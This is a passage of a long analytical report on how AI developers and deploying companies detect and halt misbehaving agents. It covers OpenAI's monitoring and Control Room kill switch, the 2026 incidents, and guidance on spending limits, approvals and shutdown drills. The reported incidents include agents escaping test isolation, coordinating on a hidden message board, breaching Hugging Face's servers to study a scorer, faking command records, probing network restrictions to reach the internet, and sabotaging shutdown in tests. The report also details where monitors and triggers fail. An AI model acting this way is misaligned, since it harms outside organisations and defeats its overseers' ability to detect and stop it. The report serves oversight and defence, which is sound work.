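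OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the agents it covers, though the figure varies considerably by type of work. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost.

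The layers keep the cost down. If a thorough investigation used as much computing as the session, investigating every session would double the bill, while investigating one in a thousand would add 0.1%. Cheaper reviewing models would save more, but OpenAI found that monitors built on Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on Terra and Luna, two other models in the GPT-5.6 family. Part of Sol's advantage came from instructions OpenAI had written with it in mind.

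Twenty per cent is a substantial cost for a company racing its competitors, and dropping the monitor is an obvious way for a less careful developer to save money. But that cost looks small beside the cost of a halt. A monitor may well pay for itself if it lets OpenAI stop one bad run early and avoid an 11-day pause like the one in September.

### Control Room

A monitor can detect a problem without stopping the agent. In September, a monitor caught an OpenAI training run reaching the internet and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after what OpenAI called "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

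On 9 November OpenAI announced a central switch called Control Room, described in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identification number tied to an approved safety case. The code attaches that number to every request it sends to an inference engine, the system that runs the model. Before answering, the engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by marking its number as stopped in Control Room, and the engine then refuses the job's next request.

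The job's code keeps running, but it gets nothing more from the model. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers constantly rewrite their code, and a safety mechanism there could easily break or disappear. The engines are far fewer and more uniform. One stop order also covers a job that uses several models, because the engines running them all check the same number.

Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job because OpenAI caches recent permissions. Checking every request with Control Room would be too slow at OpenAI's volume of traffic. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, but this would help little because the delay starts after a person or a monitoring system orders the stop. It adds about 1% to the hour that the August rules allow for an alert and a decision. In the September case, a faster switch would have saved little time because people were still unsure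 whether to use it. A monitoring system can now order the stop itself, which is a more valuable change.

OpenAI's central switch, Control Room, is also a single point of failure. OpenAI designed the engines to refuse every request if Control Room becomes unavailable, which engineers call failing closed. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system. Failing closed is the right choice for a laboratory, where an outage delays research, but it would be a harder choice for a hospital that relied on an agent to manage its supplies, because the stoppage could itself do harm.

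Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the systems serving customers are more centralised and already have ways to take a model down. Cutting off a model's output also can't undo what the model has already done. A program that an agent has copied to another company's server and started may keep running after the agent stops. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room's performance and no count of the jobs it has stopped. OpenAI also hasn't said how many of those stops were mistakes.

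### What users of Astra see

OpenAI monitors the released version of Astra with a similar system, but leaves most of the decision to the customer. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. When it flags a task from another company's software, which reaches Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops because no user is waiting to review it. Business customers can have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams. Unlike with internal cases, OpenAI's staff don't routinely review the flagged ones.

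This arrangement grew out of a monitor that OpenAI described in July for models that work for long periods. The monitor examined the whole session, because individually reasonable steps can together bypass a restriction. It could pause the work and ask the user to decide. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. The company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

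Asking the user makes sense when an agent has gone beyond what the user wanted, because the user knows the task best. It works less well when the action could harm someone else. A user in a hurry may approve an intrusion into another company's server without understanding it, and has less reason to be careful than the server's owner. False alarms make careless approval more likely, since a user who has cleared nine harmless pauses will probably pay less attention to the tenth. A person other than the user should have to approve actions that could seriously harm outsiders.

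Stopping the task is safer but can leave work half finished. An agent that halts after moving half of a company's records to a new system may leave the company worse off than if it had finished or never started. OpenAI admits that its checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The monitoring also doesn't cover every interface that developers use, and it may have less of the session to examine when a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will keep none of its data.

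### The replay of the July incident

OpenAI's main evidence that the expanded monitoring works comes from running its current monitors over records of what its agents did in July. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the activity "well before our models were able to access external services", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

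The large margin is the best part of this result because it means the claim doesn't depend on the August time limits working perfectly. Even if staff had taken two and a half hours to act, as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents more than a day before the breach.

Still, a replay run by the developer is much weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so their success on the same records may not carry over to new incidents. No independent group has published a check of the result. The replay also tested only whether the monitors would raise an alert, not whether an engineer would have believed it or whether the agents would have stopped when told to. A monitor that flagged everything would have passed too, so the result means little without the number of false alarms at the same settings. OpenAI tests its monitors on past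 incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but it hasn't published the detection rates.

The September alert is better evidence of detection because it was live and unplanned. The monitor flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But a success rate can't be estimated from one detection, and cases the monitor missed wouldn't appear in the count.

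In a more convincing test, outsiders would plant simulated attacks in live work without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long each agent took to stop. If the staff stopped 30 out of 30 attacks in time, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. The test would cover the detector, the people and the switch together, which the replay does not, but it would not come close to proving that the system can stop a catastrophe. METR and Redwood came closest to running this kind of outside test, but they tested the version that OpenAI has since replaced.

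### Anthropic and Google

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a comparable rule, with a time limit for an alert and a pause if staff can't clear it. Diario TI compared what the three companies had disclosed by 30 October.

Anthropic uses automated monitors to review transcripts of internal work afterward. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it publishes no percentages, and for some traffic it reviews only a 0.2% sample. METR found in October that human review lagged by days. In one case, Anthropic took ten weeks to discover that a model had sent a false report to the police. Reviews this slow can help Anthropic correct its next model, but they come too late to stop the agent that caused the problem.

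In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. METR reviewed the company's risk report and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the safeguards. If METR is right, slow monitoring may have been tolerable for those models, but it will become less tolerable as Anthropic trains more capable ones.

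Google DeepMind published a plan in June that treats agents as possible insider threats, like disloyal employees. A prototype reviewed a million coding tasks after the fact, and Google used it as the basis for a live monitor on Gemini Spark, one of its agents. A Google DeepMind security executive said parts of the plan were already in use, but the company hasn't specified which, and Diario TI found no published outside review. The plan proposes measuring monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect misconduct and response time. Those are the right things to measure, but Google doesn't appear to have published a target for any of them.

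## Did the triggers work in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others accessed outside systems without permission. In response, developers and testers stopped test runs, a good deal of training and one planned release. No published rule seems to have required most of these halts, and people decided on them after seeing what the agents had done. The clearest exception is a training run in September, when OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied but its staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

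| Case | What first revealed it | Time to detection | What stopped, and for how long | Who decided | Did a written trigger require the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, then an OpenAI alert on 19 July | Eight days from the first break-in to OpenAI's alert | The test and all use of the main model involved, indefinitely | OpenAI | None known |
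| OpenAI agents access a Medicare portal, June | OpenAI learned of it in August | About two months | Too late for a live halt to help | – | None known |
| Agents in AISI's tests act outside their scope, July | Unusual data transfers on 28 July | Unknown, but the stop followed within an hour | The test runs | AISI | None known |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July | Up to four months before disclosure | External cyber evaluations and some training, for several weeks | Anthropic | None known |
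| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | – | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest run until 28 August | OpenAI | In part |
| An OpenAI agent reaches the internet, 20 September | A live monitor | Within 15 minutes | The run after about two and a half hours, then work on the most capable models for 11 days | Staff on duty, then the company | Yes for the run, no for the wider pause |
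| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's internal tests | Before release | The planned October release | OpenAI | None known |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI ran the models on the ExploitGym problems without the safeguards it gives customers, and intended to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint project with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents got past this isolation and shared an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of it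 at roughly 5% in a summary with the same title.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within four hours they had worked out how to generate the right answer to any of the problems. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never built that check into its version. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the campaign therefore gained the agents no marks.

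According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers lost no data. Nothing published suggests injuries, or losses near the billion-dollar threshold in California's and New York's laws, so under those laws the incident was at most a near miss.

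Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July the company disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

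OpenAI's alert fired on 19 July, partly by luck. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research systems and were taking control of part of them. This activity, which played no part in the Hugging Face attack, set off the alert. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert would not have fired. Hugging Face would probably still have traced the attack eventually, because its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

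### Three chances to stop it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. At least three of them reached a person who could have raised the alarm.

The first was in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.

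On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared internal service to send messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

On 4 July the agents used that service so heavily that it failed. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the known gaps. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again on 8 July.

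The June alert is the most troubling of the three because detection worked. A tool flagged the activity, and the people who investigated correctly identified its source, but OpenAI had apparently not given them a rule requiring a halt. In their defence, ExploitGym is designed to make agents hack, so network scanning could easily have looked like part of the task. A trigger based on suspicious behaviour will fire constantly in a hacking test. A trigger based on authorised scope would have worked better here, because an agent that attacks the wrong machine has exceeded its scope however normal its methods look. A rule to stop any run in which an agent reached a forbidden network could have fired in May.

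The July response had a different weakness. OpenAI did impose a halt, for about two days, but it treated the event as a software fault, and fixing that fault did not make the agents less ready to look for another. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it in May. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the blog post.

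Repeated failure was another possible trigger, and it was available throughout. Before the attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The first known attempt to break out, on 8 May, also came from an agent whose task needed files it couldn't reach. A developer could therefore escalate when an agent keeps trying after repeated failures, so that a person can check whether the task is possible. An automatic halt would go too far, because agents do solve some hard problems by persisting.

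The full shutdown was slow too, taking ten days from the 19 July alert. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alert and blocked the test completely on 20 July. It reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, and it halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running. This delay explains why OpenAI later wanted a central switch.

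### What METR could check

METR's report is the best outside evidence on any of these incidents, but it covers how the agents behaved, not how OpenAI responded. Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The May events, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the effectiveness of the safeguards were out of scope. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it is complete.

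OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could state whether a removal mattered. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the text notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly 400,000 dollars. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again affected some judgement calls in the drafting. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied on AI agents to read most of them.

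METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully faked the record of a command, appearing to run one thing while running another. This matters for any trigger that depends on a transcript. The fakes METR saw were small, obvious trials, mostly aimed at fooling the automatic scorer. A developer can't assume that they will stay small, and should keep a second record that the agent can't change.

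The agents' reasoning contained plenty of evidence that a monitor could have flagged. Some agents found the message board, called it clearly unethical in their reasoning, and left. OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on these tests, so nobody saw this reasoning in time.

The test conditions limit what the attack implies about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The measurement is OpenAI's own, but a large drop is plausible. Agents in 2026 may therefore have been most dangerous inside their developers' own laboratories.

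### Other agents outside their limits

Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped one of its own tests. Agents had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that one agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to win approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

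AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so they hadn't broken out of containment. But they used the access for things nobody had approved. The institute found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. According to OpenAI's account of the runs that used its models, AISI objected because the actions involved real outside accounts and services and the task didn't require them. Those two conditions together are a good working definition of a scope violation.

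An hour is a fast response, but it is counted from when AISI noticed, and by then an agent had already approached a stranger's project. The maintainer refused the code, but a less careful one might have accepted it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier may have prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. Meta has also disclosed a case in which its models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

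On 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions by its Claude models. In one case a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in another a model worked around restrictions to reach data it wasn't supposed to have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. But several cases happened in regular use, so neither a misconfigured test nor missing safeguards can explain all of the year's incidents. Anthropic concluded that alignment training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own".

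OpenAI's slowest known detection involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI agents accessed the portal in June, but OpenAI did not learn of this until August. A live trigger cannot help when the developer finds out two months late. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access, depending on when in August it found out.

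Some misbehaviour doesn't involve a break-in. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written thousands of messages on a German wiki to coordinate with each other. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports OpenAI's view that the industry has no clear standard for disclosing events like this, which aren't security breaches in the usual sense. It is also hard to write triggers for them. A rule that fires when an agent breaks into a machine would have missed the wiki messages, even though agents that were supposed to be isolated were again communicating.

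### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI paused an experimental model before the Hugging Face attack became public. The model, which OpenAI had given to staff, could work alone for long periods and kept looking for ways around its restrictions. It was told to report only through Slack but found a way to post on public GitHub pages, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. OpenAI said it paused the model because of "incidents like these", which suggests that staff made a judgement after watching problems accumulate. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited internal use.

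The August halts were much broader. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

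OpenAI's written threshold is unlikely to have caused its two-week pause in training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points out that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development if a model became Critical. But if the two weeks were over when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, the pause began by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical.

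OpenAI's explanations don't settle what caused the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it cited both the attack and Astra in its announcement. Most likely the attack started the pause, and the evidence on Astra then kept some work on hold. On the available record, the written threshold didn't set off the first stop, but it probably contributed to the later restrictions on Astra, which is why the table has "in part".

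### September: a rule, an alert and a late stop

The incident of 20 September is the best test of a written trigger, because OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network restrictions until it found a gap, then sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the first successful exchange was about the capital of France and that the agent then sent 18 more questions. Nothing suggests that this harmed anyone, and the training process had penalised the behaviour.

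The trigger fired quickly, as the previous section described, but staff responded about two hours late. The delay did no harm in this case. The August rule gave staff 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the run, and they took about two and a half hours. The 30-minute limit applies if the alert had the highest priority, which it surely should have had, since an agent had reached the internet from a sealed run.

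OpenAI then went well beyond its rule by stopping all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and testers had attacked the system again. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that the stop lasted 11 days, and The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The 11 days match the time from the incident to the restart, but OpenAI said in its statement that it decided on the wider pause "subsequently", so some of the work may have stopped for less time.

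No known rule required the wider pause, but OpenAI's reason for it could easily become one. Its safety case for the training assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. Other runs presumably depended on the same network restrictions, so the case for them had weakened too. A sensible standing rule would be that when an assumption in a safety case turns out to be false, everything that relies on that assumption stops. OpenAI could enforce this fairly simply for agents, since every research job that runs a model as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

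OpenAI also handled the end of the September pause better than July's. In July, it patched the software and restarted the tests within two days. In September, it said in advance what it would have to establish before restarting, which matters because a halt without such a condition tends to end when somebody needs the results.

### A shelved release and Anthropic's suspension

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI found the problem itself before any customer had the model, which is how a pre-release assessment ought to work.

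It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its scope, and the company has explained the decision only by saying that it holds back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale. An outsider would need both models' results on the same test, and the pass mark, to judge whether OpenAI fixed the problem or relaxed the standard.

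Anthropic's halts attracted less attention. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A company can suspend its riskiest exercises and continue with the rest, so this is compatible with Anthropic's argument earlier that month, reported by The Next Web, that it didn't need to slow down. But Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in February, so these halts too look like decisions made after the event.

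### Is this the system working?

OpenAI sees the pauses as evidence that it can slow down when it needs to. It calls the July attack a "warning shot" and describes its halts since then as pacing. The strongest evidence for this view is the change between July and September. In July, OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. In September, it came within 15 minutes, and the company stopped its most important work for days even though the offence hurt nobody. Few companies would do that just for appearances. Forlini also reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

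Critics point out that Hugging Face was the first to notice the July attack, and that a project maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's test. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". He has also said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, so his complaint is about competence.

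The critics are right about the summer. OpenAI's tools gave a clear early warning in only one case, on 27 June, and its staff let the run continue. The improvement by September is real, but the comparison slightly overstates it, because in July OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't covering the tests at all. Good monitoring of the known runs also can't show how many incidents remain undiscovered. The Medicare case took two months to be discovered, and an agent that left no trace on anyone else's system might never be.

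The August halts are weak evidence of what a company will do about a problem that only its own staff know about, because OpenAI decided on them when the press, the police and a victim were already involved and carrying on would have been difficult. The September pause is better evidence, because OpenAI's own monitor found the problem. Even so, outsiders learn about these events largely when the company chooses to tell them. Sam Altman promised after the September pause to be as transparent as possible, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes him as leaving other companies to decide whether to disclose flaws that OpenAI's agents have found in their systems.

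The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log every incident of this kind systematically and to investigate what drove the agents' behaviour in the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. If the team that saw the message board in May had recorded it in a searchable log, the staff who found one on 27 June could have learned that agents had been getting onto the internet for a month.

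## How do organisations that use agents set stop rules?

Companies that deploy someone else's model build most of their stop rules from limits on which accounts the agent can use, how much it can spend and which machines it can contact. They control this access, but they usually can't inspect the model's internal activity the way OpenAI's own monitors do. Published guidance helps them decide what to limit, but they have to choose nearly all the numbers themselves.

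### What the guidance asks for

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which maps AI risks to existing frameworks, finds that all the guidance written specifically for agents appeared in 2025 and 2026, and that other frameworks cover agents thinly.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the older, general documents, is voluntary and sets no limits. Mondaq's *AI platform risk assessments why 2026 is the year for action*, a legal commentary, advises companies that apply the framework to set up a risk committee and define their own thresholds and escalation procedures. NIST has since started work on standards for agents, focusing on interoperability and security, according to a blog post, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as Berkeley Publishes Risk Framework* (2026).

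*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites two international standards from 2023 that are similarly general, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. Under standards of this kind, a company decides how much risk it accepts and follows an orderly process, so two companies could both comply even if one stops its agent at a loss of $1,000 and the other at $1 million.

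IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, comes closest to offering a method in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It tells deployers to consider how much damage an error would do, whether it could be undone, and how freely the agent acts. It says they should then require a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and set alerts for events such as too many repeated tool calls within a given time. Each alert should have its own response. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may pause the agent until someone reviews it, and a catastrophic malfunction may call for terminating the agent. IMDA gives no figures and leaves each organisation to judge whether its residual risk is tolerable. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore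 Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The University of California, Berkeley published a risk-management profile for agents in February 2026, extending NIST's framework. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), the profile recommends that a person check in after a set period of unsupervised activity or a set number of calls to outside software, or when the agent requests something beyond its scope. It also recommends an automatic shutdown when the agent breaches a threshold.

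The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. According to press accounts, the NCSC advises organisations to limit what their agents can reach, monitor higher-risk agents in real time and, as DIGIT reports, name the people responsible for them. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* adds that the controls should depend partly on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept.

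An earlier NCSC document comes closer to setting a threshold. Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, quotes its rule that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, the requirement to understand an agent's actions would exclude most agents, because nobody can fully explain why a large model does what it does. The containment requirement is the most useful because a company can test it.

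### Live triggers

Companies commonly use six kinds of trigger while an agent is running. Each of them misses something important.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Runaway purchases and repeated payments | Harm that costs the company nothing |
| Rate of tool calls | Endless loops, and floods of requests that could overload another system | One harmful call, or a slow series of them |
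| Volume of data read | Bulk copying of records | A single password, or slow copying below the limit |
| Repeated refusals of permission | An agent looking for a way around its restrictions | An agent with so much access that nothing refuses it |
| New destination | Contact with a machine or account outside the authorised scope | Misuse of a permitted destination |
| Action that nobody can undo | Deletions, payments and messages, before they happen | Damage built up from small reversible steps |

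The trigger for refused permissions produces the fewest alerts at the companies that set permissions most carelessly, because an agent with an administrator's password is almost never refused. The trigger for new destinations can also miss leaks, because a coding agent that uses a public code-sharing site for its work could publish the company's secrets there without contacting a new destination.

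In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests routing all of an agent's tool calls through a gateway, a server that can inspect them. The gateway could check for sudden jumps in call rates, unusually large data requests and repeated refusals. It also lets an organisation count activity across many agents in one place.

A company can base its first limits on ordinary use. Suppose a customer-service agent works around the clock, opens 30 customer records an hour on average, and has never opened more than 80. A stop at 200 an hour would not interrupt normal work and would quickly halt an agent that tried to copy a database of 500,000 records. But an agent that opened 190 an hour would never reach that limit, and it would copy the whole database in about 110 days. A second limit of 30,000 records a month, compared with a usual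 21,600, would stop that agent within a week. Most rate triggers need both a limit for sudden bursts and one for slow accumulation.

When a company bases its limits on past use, any misconduct by the agent during the measurement period becomes part of the baseline. Somebody should check what the agent was doing during that period as well as how much it did.

### Who approves what

A person can't approve every action, so many companies sort actions by whether they can be undone. One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, did this with its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on the severity of an error, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent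 diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

The approach is sensible, but reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible and puts them in its lowest tier. An engineer can reset a password again in seconds, but if the first reset went to an impostor, nothing can undo what the impostor has already read. A company should ask whether it can reverse the consequences of an action, and how soon it would find out that it needed to.

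Stanford Law School criticises Berkeley's checkpoints because they come too late. An agent may search, fetch data and delegate work to another agent in one continuous run, so it may have made the important decisions by the time a counter reaches its limit. This is a real weakness of counters, since the fifth call may do the damage when the checkpoint comes at the hundredth. But agents are easier to interrupt than the criticism suggests. Every tool call passes through software that the deployer can control, and which can hold any call until a person approves it. Requiring approval can stop a single act, so it works well alongside counters, which can catch a pattern across calls.

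Reviewers also become less attentive over time. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds is probably not reading the requests. A low rejection rate could also mean that the agent rarely proposes bad actions. The company can check which explanation is right by including a few test requests that any attentive reviewer would refuse.

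IMDA recommends denying an action by default if no reviewer is available. This is right for payments and deletions, but urgent work also needs a person who can take over.

### Suspending an agent in stages

Stopping an agent completely can do damage, so a company may want to withdraw the agent's powers gradually. It can block the one suspicious action, then make all access read-only, then pause the agent with its work saved, and finally revoke its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach other systems). Each stage is more disruptive but safer than the one before. Gradual suspension suits ambiguous cases, but if an agent has broken into somebody else's machine, the company should go straight to the last stage.

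Revoking an agent's credentials works even if the agent ignores instructions. Stanford Law School notes that Berkeley's profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. A model that sabotages shutdown may also ignore a request to stop, but it can't use a bank account that no longer accepts its key.

The company has to prepare to revoke an agent's access before the need arises. If ten agents share one key, the company can't cut off a faulty one without stopping the other nine. If an agent uses an employee's own account, revoking access locks out the employee. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and recording all agent identities in a central register. It also recommends permissions that expire after a set time or session. A key that lasts 15 minutes limits the damage even if nobody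 notices a problem.

Sub-agents complicate this, because stopping the agent that created them doesn't stop them. If an agent has handed parts of its task to five others with their own keys, the company has to know that all five exist and revoke six sets of access. A company can instead issue every sub-agent's key through the parent's, so that cancelling the parent's key cancels the rest. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, the NCSC also advises that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. This stops agents that the company has lost track of, if they depend on those links.

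### Checking that a stopped agent has stopped

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a test called a stand-down drill. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article argues that organisations should also run the drill on agents working as a team, and should give agents no access until they are sure the agents will obey.

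The first recommendation is excellent. The second relies too much on the agent's obedience, which drills cannot guarantee. A company's stop mechanism should work whether or not the agent cooperates, and its drills should test that.

In a useful drill, staff might start several agents on a long task in a copy of the company's systems. They wait until the agents have delegated some work and scheduled some for later, then give the stop order without warning the people on duty. They measure the time until the last action, try each of the agents' old access keys to see whether it still works, and look for sub-agents that are still running. They should keep watching for longer than the longest scheduled delay, because a system that looks quiet at five in the afternoon may have a job set for midnight. They should also rely on the records of the tools that the agents used, since agents can fake their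 own records, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

A stop procedure that passes ten drills could still fail about one time in four, so drills are better at exposing a broken procedure than at proving that one is reliable. A company should repeat them whenever it connects a new tool to an agent.

No sound survey appears to show how many companies could pass such a drill. The nearest figure comes from a 2026 McKinsey survey of about 500 organisations. Only about a third rated themselves at level three or higher for maturity in strategy, governance and control of agents, according to Openlayer, which sells AI monitoring tools. This is some evidence of weak preparation, but a company can have a mature governance committee and still have no working way to cut off an agent. A better survey would ask when the company last ordered a running agent to stop and how many minutes later the agent took its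 last action.

### An agent that pays invoices

In an invented example, a company receives 100 invoices on a normal day. An agent checks each one against the original order and can issue the payment. Forty of the invoices are for 2,000 dollars or less and total about 20,000 dollars. The other sixty are larger.

| Level | Number | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
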